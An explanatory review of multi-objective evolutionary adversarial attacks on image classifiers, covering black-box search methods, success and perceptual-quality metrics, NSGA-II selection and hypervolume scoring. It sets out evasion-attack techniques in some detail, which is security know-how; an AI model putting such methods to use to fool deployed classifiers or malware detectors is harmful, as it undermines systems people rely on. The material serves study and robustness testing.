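# Multi-objective evolutionary attacks on machine learning models: trading output quality against attack success

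## Adversarial examples, evolutionary search and Pareto dominance

A machine learning model that is right on nearly all ordinary inputs can still fail on an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to fool the model but that a person would judge the same as the original. The alteration is called a perturbation. An evolutionary algorithm can search for adversarial examples by keeping a set of altered copies of an input, discarding the worse ones and breeding new copies from the better ones. A multi-objective evolutionary attack scores each copy on at least two objectives, usually how close it comes to fooling the model and how little it differs from the original, and returns a range of attacks instead of a single one.

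Researchers had shown adversarial examples against simple spam filters by 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew wide attention by showing that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different data. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered copy looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) recounts.

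Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of *n* input numbers by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight of, say, 0.01, the total moves by almost 19, although no single number has moved by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size barely moves the total, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Another explanation is that models rely on features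 of an image that people do not use.

Training a model on adversarial examples cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% in one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits. But *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, still lists defence as an open challenge and notes that this kind of training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

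### What the attacker can see

Random noise mostly cancels out, so an attacker has to find the right direction in which to change each pixel. How hard this is depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access and can use the model's weights to compute its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the model's error, and how strongly. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one gradient computation per image.

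In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Each input that gets a response counts as one query. A score-based attack uses the scores that some models return for every class. For example, the panda photograph might score 0.91 for "panda" and 0.03 for "gibbon". If a small change to the image moves these scores to 0.88 and 0.04, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the top label is still "panda". Other models return only the top label. A label-only attacker would get "panda" for both images and could not tell whether a change helped until the label changed.

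Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. An attacker who slips doctored pictures into the training data, or changes the labels, is poisoning the model, because training then produces a different model. After deployment, the weights stay fixed, and unless they are public, an outsider can only query the model with inputs of their choice. Searching for adversarial examples belongs to this stage and is usually called evasion.

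A black-box attacker can still estimate the gradient from the model's scores by changing one input number at a time and measuring how the scores change. This takes two queries per number. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculate that a single step of this attack on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, would take 536,406 queries. ZOO, the earlier attack they were discussing, needs fewer because it changes only a sample of the numbers at each step, but it is still slow. An attacker can also train a substitute model and attack it with full access, but the resulting adversarial examples only sometimes work on the real target.

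### One generation of an evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms do not use the gradient. GenAttack is a convenient example because its steps are close to those of a textbook genetic algorithm. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify the panda photograph as "gibbon".

The search first creates a population of copies of the photograph, each with its own random noise kept within a preset limit. It sends every copy to the model and combines each copy's scores into one number, its fitness. GenAttack defines fitness as the logarithm of the "gibbon" score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the other scores, so fitness increases when the "gibbon" score rises or the sum of the others falls.

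The search then selects parents, favoring copies with higher fitness. If one copy gets a "gibbon" score of 0.02 and another 0.04, their fitness values are about −3.9 and −3.2, and with the selection rule at a neutral setting the second copy is about twice as likely to be picked. Weaker copies can still be picked, which keeps the population from becoming too similar too early. The best copy passes into the next generation unchanged, so the search never loses its best result so far.

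Two parents then produce a child by crossover. The child takes each pixel value from one parent or the other, with odds that depend on the parents' fitness. If one parent has useful noise in the sky and the other in the fur, some children will have both. Mutation adds random noise to a few of the child's values, and clipping then brings any value past the limit back within it. The children and the surviving best copy form the new generation. The cycle repeats until the model classifies the image as "gibbon" or the maximum number of generations is reached.

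This procedure only needs to know which candidates did better, not how steeply the model's score changes with a given pixel. It therefore works on models that have no usable gradient, and defences that hide or scramble gradients don't affect it. Such defences were common. Alzantot and colleagues cite an analysis of nine defences published at a leading conference in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access. The analysis found that seven of them relied on missing or misleading gradients. The drawback of the procedure is that it needs many queries, because each candidate takes at least one to evaluate and most random changes do nothing. The search progresses by accumulating the rare changes that help. It is harder still when the model returns only labels, because all the candidates still labelled "panda" tie unless the attacker finds another way to rank them.

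### Dominance and the Pareto front

GenAttack ranks its candidates on a single number and handles quality by limiting the amount of change. It treats all changes within that limit as equally good. An attacker or tester may not know where to set the limit. The alternative is to minimize the amount of change as a second objective, which requires a way to compare candidates on two numbers at once, a problem that also arises when choosing a flat.

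| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|
| A | €700 | 50 minutes |
| B | €900 | 30 minutes |
| C | €950 | 35 minutes |
| D | €1,300 | 10 minutes |

Flat B is cheaper than C and also closer, so B dominates C, and a tenant who cares only about rent and travel has no reason to take C. None of A, B and D dominates another. For example, A is €200 a month cheaper than B but adds 20 minutes of travel each way. Which of the three is best depends on how the tenant weighs rent against travel time.

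*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) defines dominance for candidates with several objective values, all to be minimised. Candidate *y* dominates candidate *z* if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one, that is, if *yᵢ* ≤ *zᵢ* for every objective *i* and *yⱼ* < *zⱼ* for at least one objective *j*. B would therefore also dominate a flat at €900 and 35 minutes, even though their rents are equal. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that no possible candidate dominates, here the three pairs (700, 50), (900, 30) and (1,300, 10). It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth had described the idea earlier.

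For the panda photograph, the two objectives could be the score the model still gives "panda" and the size of the perturbation. A copy with a "panda" score of 0.40 and a perturbation of size 8 dominates one with a score of 0.45 and a perturbation of size 10. No altered copy can match the original photograph's perturbation of zero, so nothing dominates the original and it sits at one end of the front, even though it doesn't fool the model. A front can run from the original, through slightly altered copies that fail, to heavily altered ones that succeed, and the interesting part is usually where the copies begin to succeed.

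With four flats, anyone can check the front by hand. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits, and no search can compare them all. A search instead returns a found front, the undominated candidates among those it tried, and better ones may exist outside that set.

An evolutionary algorithm suits this task because it maintains a population of candidates. It can spread them along the Pareto front, rather than converge on one best answer, and so find many trade-offs in a single run. The standard algorithms NSGA-II and MOEA/D do this in different ways. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish stating preferences before the search, for instance as weights on the objectives, from choosing afterwards among the trade-offs found. Comparing candidates by dominance makes it possible to choose afterwards.

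### From one objective to two

Researchers used evolutionary search to fool image classifiers before anyone used it to make adversarial examples of photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that networks assigned to familiar classes with great confidence. For handwritten digits, confidence reached 99.99% in fewer than 50 generations. Output quality was not a concern because these images had no original to stay close to. It was a concern in computer security, where an attack on a malware detector had to keep the malware working. EvadeML, described in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), used only a detector's scores to evolve malicious PDF files until the detector accepted them, while keeping the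 files malicious.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, October 2017) made evolutionary search well known in this field. The attack changes exactly one pixel, to any colour, so each candidate is five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. It uses differential evolution, a variant of evolutionary search that makes a child by adding to one candidate a scaled difference between two others. The child replaces its own parent if it scores better. The search keeps 400 candidates for at most 100 rounds and omits crossover. A full run takes around 40,000 queries for one attempt at one target class.

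The headline result is that changing one pixel could push 68.36% of the test images into at least one wrong class, averaged over three networks. Those images came from a Kaggle competition's version of the CIFAR-10 collection, in which many pictures had already been blurred, rotated or corrupted with bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 images, with a more restricted attack, the rates for the three networks were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. On larger ImageNet photographs, against a single older network, the rate was 16.04%. It is still remarkable that one pixel can be enough, although the attack usually failed on clean images.

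GenAttack, which followed in May 2018, makes small changes to many pixels rather than a large change to one. Its main appeal was that it needed fewer queries. Alzantot and colleagues report about 2,126 times fewer than ZOO on handwritten digits, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer against Inception-v3. GenAttack and the one-pixel attack both limit the allowed change beforehand and then optimise for fooling the model. A successful run yields one adversarial example and gives little evidence of whether half the change would have been enough.

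Attacks with separate objectives appeared within months. In November 2018, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018) evolved sound recordings for both closeness to the original audio and errors in the transcript, in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*. Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020) did something similar for images in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, first presented in 2019. They describe their work as the first attempt to design adversarial examples with evolutionary multi-objective optimisation, but this can hold only for images because the speech paper came earlier.

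Some recent evolutionary attacks still use a single fitness score instead of the newer Pareto ranking. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, combine their objectives into one score and evolve the inputs to an image generator, with success rates of up to 35% for digits and 75% for object pictures. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses one objective plus penalties to search for a single perturbation that works across many images, and reports higher success with smaller perturbations than existing methods for that task. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead ranks candidates by Pareto front, on the grounds that weighted sums often need fine tuning to keep one objective from outweighing the rest. When attacking a model, it orders candidates on the same front at random to keep the search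 from settling too soon on one kind of attack.

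## What counts as attack success and what counts as quality

A multi-objective search selects candidates only by their scores for attack success and quality, so a poorly chosen metric can produce attacks that score well but are useless in practice.

### Measuring success

The simplest success objective is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, which the search tries to lower. Suzuki and colleagues use it in their basic set-up, and so do Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, an attack on larger photographs. But this probability does not always settle whether the model is wrong. Take two altered copies of a frog photograph and a model with four classes:

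| Copy | Frog | Deer | Cat | Truck | Margin | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.05 | deer |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | frog |

A search that minimises the frog probability ranks copy 2, which fails, above copy 1, which fools the model. With *K* classes, a correct-class probability above 1/2 means the model is right and one below 1/*K* means it is wrong. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For a model with 1,000 classes, that range runs from 0.1% to 50%. One of Suzuki and colleagues' altered cat photographs was labelled "envelope" with a probability of only 13.6%. Their search required the cat probability to fall below 40%, so a candidate at 30% could have met the requirement while the model still labelled it a cat.

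The margin has no such gap. If *s*ᵢ(*x*) is the score of class *i* for input *x*, and *y* is the correct class, the margin is

*m*(*x*) = *s*ᵧ(*x*) − max *s*ᵢ(*x*), with the maximum taken over all classes *i* other than *y*.

A negative margin always means a wrong label. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses the margin with its sign reversed, so its attacks maximise it. The paper computes the margin from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Using logits instead of probabilities never changes the margin's sign, but it can change which of two candidates has the lower margin.

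Once the label has flipped, lowering the margin further does not make the attack more successful. Suppose one copy has a margin of −0.05 and a perturbation of size 4, and another has a margin of −0.60 and a perturbation of size 9. The model misclassifies both. Neither dominates the other, so a Pareto search keeps both, and it can fill much of its population with larger and larger perturbations that only increase the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Replacing the margin *m* with max(*m*, 0) prevents this, because both copies then score zero on the success objective and the one with the smaller perturbation dominates.

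Suzuki and colleagues get a similar effect in one experiment by making success a condition. Every candidate must bring the model's probability for "frog" below 0.2, and the two objectives are then the number of pixels changed and the total size of the perturbation. The model labelled three of the resulting images "deer", with confidences of 50.3%, 45.9% and 41.8%, so the three are equally successful as attacks on the label.

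In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the model should give. The margin to minimise is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class. If the target is "truck", copy 1 in the table has a targeted margin of 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, so it is far from success even though it succeeds as an untargeted attack. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable.

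Attack success also depends on which labels count as wrong. Before any alteration, the model assigned the cat photograph 60.8% for "tabby" and 30.4% for "tiger cat". A small change to the image could swap those two, which would be a success if every label except "tabby" counted as wrong. Suzuki and colleagues instead accepted tiger cat, Egyptian cat, lynx and a few similar labels as correct, which makes the attack harder and the result more meaningful.

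A very negative margin can still be useful if the altered image has to fool the model after rotation or some other processing, but it makes more sense to measure directly whether it does. Suzuki and colleagues did so for rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction, minimising three objectives: the mean probability of "frog" over the rotations, the standard deviation of that probability, and the size of the perturbation.

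Suzuki and colleagues added the standard deviation because a mean can hide an occasional failure. If the frog probability is 0.10 at each of nine angles, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is zero. If it is zero at eight angles and 0.90 at the ninth, the mean is still 0.10, but the standard deviation is about 0.28, and the model recognises the frog at the ninth angle. A low standard deviation means little by itself, because an unaltered photograph that the model recognises equally well at every angle also has one. Their search excluded such candidates by requiring a mean below 0.5 and an unrotated probability below 0.1. Minimising the highest probability over all angles would express the goal more directly.

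For the one altered frog reported in detail, the probability the model assigns to "frog" averages 2.4% over nine angles and never exceeds 5.9%. For the unaltered photograph, the average is 75%. But the model already mistook the unaltered frog for a cat at two of the nine angles, so the attack changed the outcome at seven.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most quality objectives measure how far the altered input is from the original. Write δᵢ for the change to input number *i*, out of *n* numbers in all. The common measures are:

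- *l*₀, the count of numbers that changed at all
- *l*₁ = Σ|δᵢ|, the total change
- *l*₂ = √(Σδᵢ²), the Euclidean size
- *l*∞ = max|δᵢ|, the largest single change
- root mean square error (RMSE) = √(Σδᵢ²/*n*), which is *l*₂ divided by √*n*

Apart from RMSE, these measures are all *p*-norms, given by (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*), with *l*₀ and *l*∞ as special cases for *p* = 0 and *p* = ∞. The higher *p* is, the more the largest changes dominate the result.

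These measures can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. For example, in a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels (*n* = 1,024), one perturbation might change a single pixel by 200 brightness levels out of 255, while another changes 100 pixels by 4 levels each.

| Measure | 1 pixel changed by 200 | 100 pixels changed by 4 | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *l*₀ | 1 | 100 | single pixel |
| *l*₁ | 200 | 400 | single pixel |
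| *l*₂ | 200 | 40 | 100 pixels |
| *l*∞ | 200 | 4 | 100 pixels |
| RMSE | 6.25 | 1.25 | 100 pixels |

The first perturbation is a glaring speck and the second a faint texture. Minimising *l*₀ or *l*₁ favours the speck, while minimising *l*₂ favours the texture. Wang and colleagues began with three objectives, the correct-class probability, *l*₀ and *l*₂, then dropped *l*₀, arguing that it sometimes agrees with *l*₂. The two norms may often agree, but they rank these two perturbations differently. Wang and colleagues partly compensated by choosing an algorithm that favours perturbations with few changed pixels.

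In a colour image, some researchers count changed pixels and others count changed colour values, so recolouring one pixel can give an *l*₀ of 1 or 3. The measured change also depends on which image is compared with the original. One version of Suzuki and colleagues' attack converts the image into frequencies and back, which slightly degrades the picture even when the search changes nothing. They therefore computed RMSE between the original and the final image to include this damage.

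The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches instead of individual pixels. For a patch *x* of the original and the matching patch *y* of the altered image, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, the usual form is

SSIM(*x*, *y*) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, that prevent division by values near zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches. It lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 only when the two images are identical (*DSSIM*, 2022). A search that minimises its objectives can use 1 − SSIM.

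Two changes to an image can have the same RMSE but different SSIM values. Suppose a textured patch has a mean brightness of 120 and a variance of 900. Brightening every pixel by 10 gives an SSIM of 0.997, while moving each pixel up or down by 10 at random gives about 0.949. The RMSE is 10 in both cases. In a nearly flat patch with a variance of 4, such as clear sky, the same random noise gives an SSIM of about 0.40. This matches how people see grain, which is more visible in a clear sky than in grass. However, *Understanding SSIM* (2020) found that SSIM gives unexpected or even invalid results on some real image pairs, and pointed out that its definition doesn't specify a colour space. Two teams can therefore compute different SSIM values for the same pair of images.

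### Which measures match what people see

Studies comparing these measures with human ratings seem at first to conflict. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues attacked twelve photographs with six gradient-based methods, each at five strengths, to produce 360 altered images. Eighteen people in a controlled viewing room saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the average ratings, where 1 would mean that the measure orders the images exactly as the average ratings do.

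| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion, a model of human vision | 0.973 |
| *l*₂ | 0.958 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| *l*₀ | 0.915 |
| *l*∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that the norms are unsuitable and that image-quality measures should replace them. This seems right for *l*∞, but it is too harsh for *l*₂, at least in a Pareto search, because dominance depends only on which of two candidates scores lower. Peak signal-to-noise ratio is RMSE on a logarithmic scale, so it ranks images of equal size in the same order as *l*₂, and the two measures tie exactly. SSIM does slightly worse than both.

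Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, set a harder test of whether a measure of image change matches human perception. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration step by step until they could just notice it. There were ten kinds of alteration, from a single red value to the whole image, including two standard adversarial attacks. If a measure matches perception, it should give about the same value for all the just-noticeable versions of one photograph. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed the attention checks.

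The median distance at which people noticed a change differed widely between alterations of the same image. For the panda, the median *l*₁ was 8,928 when 96 scattered pixels changed in all three colours, and 1,068,581 for one of the adversarial attacks, about 120 times as much. For the macaw, the median *l*₂ was 1,049 for one alteration and 4,402 for another. For the cat, the median *l*∞ was 35 for a small rectangle and 12 for a larger one.

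No *p*-norm reliably measures how noticeable a change is, because a norm ignores where the changes are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by equal steps, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. At any given step, both changes have the same size under every *p*-norm, but people noticed the one around the eyes at a median step of 37 and the scattered one only at 62. SSIM also failed their test. The 3-norm varied least across the just-noticeable images, but it still varied a good deal.

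The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Fezza and colleagues mostly varied the strength of broadly similar noise, from invisible to ugly, and almost any measure of size will increase with strength. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant and varied the shape and location of the alteration. An evolutionary search is closer to Sen and colleagues' study, because its population can contain a speck, a faint texture and a patch of colour at the same time, and the quality objective has to rank them against each other.

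LPIPS, a learned measure, handles such mixtures better. It passes both images through a neural network trained on photographs, normalises the internal activations at several layers, and takes the Euclidean distance between them. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 image pairs. Viewers saw each image for a second, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack, including warping and recolouring, each at three strengths. Average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of viewers who saw a difference, a stronger correlation than *l*₂ had. This correlation compares averages for 21 attack settings, so it is weaker evidence of how well LPIPS judges any single image.

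Sen and colleagues found network distances a poor match for human perception, but they used only the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, which was also the model under attack. Adversarial attacks work by changing a network's internal response, so this distance is bound to be large for them. For equally noticeable changes to the macaw image, the distance was 13.6 for an adversarial attack and 1.8 for scattered red dots.

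### Fidelity, naturalness and function

All the measures so far assess fidelity, or likeness to the original. Fezza and colleagues distinguish this from image quality, which is how good a picture looks when judged on its own. In many real settings, viewers of an altered image have never seen the original, so what matters is naturalness, meaning whether anything about the image looks suspicious.

An adversarial image can be far from the original by every norm and still look natural to people. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) evolves sequences of Instagram-style photo filters. Each filter has a strength *s* between 0 and 1, and the output is (1 − *s*) times the original plus *s* times the filtered version. A filter can change every pixel considerably, which makes every norm large, but people are used to filtered photographs.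 The paper therefore sets no limit on the norm, and its second objective is the share of attacks that a detector catches.

Testing naturalness requires a different experiment from testing fidelity. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw pairs of images, one an unaltered photograph and the other with adversarially changed colours or textures. They saw each pair for three seconds and picked the realistic image. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the altered image about half the time. They picked the recoloured images 47.6% of the time and the retextured ones 43.3%. With at least 6,000 judgements per attack, the retextured images' shortfall from 50% is too large to be luck, so workers could spot them slightly better than chance.

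Function is whether the input still does its job. An altered malicious PDF has to remain malicious, an altered program has to run, and a person has to still give an altered photograph its original label. A conspicuous sticker on a road sign lowers both fidelity and naturalness, but drivers can still read the sign. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see in an image even though the norm of the change is small. If an altered 7 now looks like a 1 to everyone, a model that answers "1" is correct, and the attack has failed whatever its scores. The same paper notes that a barely noticeable rotation or shift gives a large norm.

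### Searching against an imperfect measure

Even a measure that agrees well with people on ordinary examples can become less reliable once a search optimises it. Any measure underestimates the visible change in some images. A search keeps candidates with low scores, which include both images close to the original and images whose change the measure underestimates. As selection gets stricter, the second group can make up a larger share of what the search keeps. When researchers measure the correlation with human judgement on images from other attacks, they leave these candidates out.

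A simple calculation gives one such case. Brightening every pixel of the same textured patch by 40 levels, almost a sixth of the full range, is plainly visible. Yet the result has an SSIM of 0.96, higher than the 0.949 for random noise a quarter of the size. If the brightening also causes the model to make an error, a search that minimises 1 − SSIM will rank it above the fainter noise.

Learned measures have the same weakness. In a test on 30 photographs, *E-LPIPS* (2019) used an optimiser to find images that were within a small LPIPS distance of the source but looked "wildly different" from it. The optimiser also found images that looked almost identical to the source but had a large LPIPS distance from it, 1.74 times the average distance between unrelated photographs with one version of the measure and 3.12 times with another. *LipSim* (2023) found that tiny changes have a similar effect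 on DreamSim, a newer learned measure, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used invisible changes to reverse a measure's ranking of which of two images was closer to a third.

When the measure overestimates a change, the attack search discards a good candidate and the front it finds looks worse than it should. The more misleading error is underestimating a change, which puts an ugly image on the front with an excellent quality score. Only the first E-LPIPS test concerns this error.

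That test shows that such images exist and that an optimiser can find them when that is its objective. An attack search, however, is rewarded for fooling the model, not for causing visible damage. Laidlaw and colleagues tested two attacks that optimised against a classifier within an LPIPS limit. The damage people saw in those images still rose with LPIPS, much as it did for the other attacks. How misleading a search's results are therefore depends on how often alterations that the quality measure fails to detect also fool the model. One precaution is to rescore the front with a measure that the search did not optimise and to show a sample to people.

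*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an evolutionary search that replaces the formula with human judgement. In each round, a person picks the 5 images out of 20 that look closest to the source. When twenty participants made such choices, they largely agreed with one another, and their ranking differed from the one that *l*₁ gives. The drawback is that a person has to judge the images in every round. The images for that comparison came from three rounds of search, whereas Suzuki and colleagues ran 1,000 generations with a population of 500 to attack one small picture of a frog.

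## How the search builds a set of trade-offs

An evolutionary search keeps a fixed number of candidates, so it has to discard some in every generation. With one objective, it can drop the worst scorers, but with two, dominance can't rank every pair of candidates. For example, if one copy has 90 changed pixels and fools the model, and another has 40 and fails, neither dominates the other. The standard algorithms differ mainly in how they choose among such candidates.

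### One generation of NSGA-II

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced NSGA-II. Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, call it the most intensively used multi-objective evolutionary algorithm in real-world applications. Each generation starts with *N* parents and has five steps:

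1. Breed *N* children by crossover and mutation, and evaluate them.
2. Merge parents and children into one pool of 2*N* candidates.
3. Sort the pool into fronts. The first front holds every candidate that nothing in the pool dominates. The second holds every candidate that only members of the first front dominate, and so on.
4. Fill the next population with whole fronts, best first, until a front no longer fits.
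5. Fill the remaining places from that front with the candidates that have the largest crowding distance.

Suppose an attack minimises both the margin and the number of changed pixels. Seven altered copies of a photograph are enough to show the steps, although a real pool has an even number of candidates.

| Candidate | Margin | Changed pixels | Fools the model | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | no | 1 |
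| B | 0.35 | 10 | no | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | no | 1 |
| D | −0.05 | 90 | yes | 1 |
| E | −0.40 | 300 | yes | 1 |
| F | 0.15 | 60 | no | 2 |
| G | −0.10 | 320 | yes | 2 |

C dominates F because it has a lower margin and fewer changed pixels, and E dominates G for the same reason. From A to E, each candidate has a lower margin but more changed pixels than the one before, so none of the five dominates another.

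To find the fronts, NSGA-II compares every pair of candidates and records how many others dominate each one and which ones it dominates. A to E have a count of zero and form the first front. For each member of that front, the algorithm then subtracts one from the count of every candidate that member dominates. F and G drop from one to zero and form the second front. This sorting needs no further queries, because the model has already scored every candidate.

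If the next population has six places, A to E all go in, and F and G compete for the last one. If it has four, even the first front is too large, and crowding distance decides who stays. NSGA-II sorts the front by each objective in turn. The two candidates at the ends get an infinite distance. Each of the others gets the gap between its two neighbours, divided by the range of that objective on the front, and the algorithm adds up the results over the objectives. Here the margin has a range of 1.00 and the pixel count a range of 300:

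- B: (0.60 − 0.10)/1.00 + (40 − 0)/300 = 0.50 + 0.13 = 0.63
- C: (0.35 + 0.05)/1.00 + (90 − 10)/300 = 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.67
- D: (0.10 + 0.40)/1.00 + (300 − 40)/300 = 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37

B has the smallest crowding distance, so NSGA-II removes it and keeps A, C, D and E. To choose parents for the next round, NSGA-II repeatedly draws two candidates at random and picks the one from the better front or, if both are in the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance.

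### Which candidates survive

Three of the five candidates on the first front do not fool the model, and one of those, A, is the unaltered photograph. A is at one end of the front, so its crowding distance is infinite and it keeps its place in every generation. Some attacks deliberately include the unaltered image in their starting population. Suzuki and colleagues add it to theirs. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022), which targets models that locate and label the objects in a picture (object detectors), starts its search from 100 random perturbations and one that changes nothing.

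Many candidates on a front normally fail to fool the model. In *PICA*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) ran NSGA-II with 50 candidates and up to 10,000 evaluations per photograph. They reported that only a few candidates on each front fooled the model, and they took the successful one with the smallest *l*₂ change as the result.

This works only if the smallest successful attack is still in the population at the end, and crowding distance does not guarantee that. Suppose two candidates join the first front, one on either side of D. One has a margin of 0.02 and changes 80 pixels, and the other has a margin of −0.10 and changes 110. D's crowding distance falls to 0.22, the smallest on the front, so the search discards D first. The smallest successful attack left then changes 110 pixels instead of 90.

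An attacker can avoid this loss by storing every successful candidate outside the population, which takes no extra queries. Replacing negative margins with zero also works, because D then dominates E and every other successful copy with more changed pixels. D becomes an end of the front and has an infinite crowding distance, so the guaranteed place goes to the successful attack that changes the fewest pixels instead of the one that makes the model most confident in a wrong answer.

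NSGA-II can also leave gaps, because it calculates all the distances only once, before it removes any candidates. Suppose the original front also contains a near-copy of C, with a margin of 0.09 and 42 changed pixels, and the algorithm must remove two of the six candidates. C and its near-copy are close together, so they have the smallest distances, 0.37 and 0.32. NSGA-II removes both, leaving nothing between 10 and 90 changed pixels. If the algorithm recalculates after each removal, it removes the near-copy first, which raises C's distance to 0.67, and then removes B. Zheng and Doerr prove that standard NSGA-II can lose points of the Pareto front that it had already found, and report that recalculating greatly reduces the problem. They also prove, for two standard test problems, that a large enough population prevents such losses.

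Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two earlier algorithms on nine test problems whose Pareto fronts are known. After 25,000 evaluations, NSGA-II had the best spread of candidates on all nine and came closest to the Pareto front on seven. One problem, ZDT4, has about 800 billion false fronts, which a search can leave only by making a large change to a candidate. NSGA-II got stuck on one of them, but its candidates were well spread along it. It reached the true front after Deb and colleagues changed a setting to allow larger mutations.

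A smooth, well-filled front is weak evidence that no better attacks exist. Deb and colleagues could measure the distance to the true front on their test problems, but nobody knows where that front lies for an image classifier. The test problems were also small, with at most 30 variables, far fewer than the number of pixels in even a tiny photograph.

### Scoring a front by hypervolume

To compare two searches, researchers need to compare two fronts, and they usually do so by hypervolume. This is the size of the region that a front dominates, up to a reference point that the researcher chooses. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it for a set of points *S* and a reference point *r* as

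*H*(*S*) = size of the set of all points *q* with *p* ≤ *q* ≤ *r* for at least one *p* in *S*,

where *p* ≤ *q* means that *p* is no worse than *q* on any objective. With two objectives, the region is an area that can be cut into rectangular slices. For the example, take a reference point with a margin of 0.70 and 350 changed pixels. The height of each slice is 0.70 minus the lowest margin available for that number of pixels.

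| Changed pixels | Best candidate | Width × height | Area | Part with margin above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | A | 10 × 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 to 40 | B | 30 × 0.35 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 40 to 90 | C | 50 × 0.60 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 90 to 300 | D | 210 × 0.75 | 157.5 | 147.0 |
| 300 to 350 | E | 50 × 1.10 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Total | | | 254.0 | 223.5 |

Hypervolume is popular for three good reasons. If every point of one front is matched or beaten by a point of a second front, but not vice versa, the second front always scores higher. The Pareto front has the highest possible score. Changing an objective's units changes the scores but not the ranking of the fronts.

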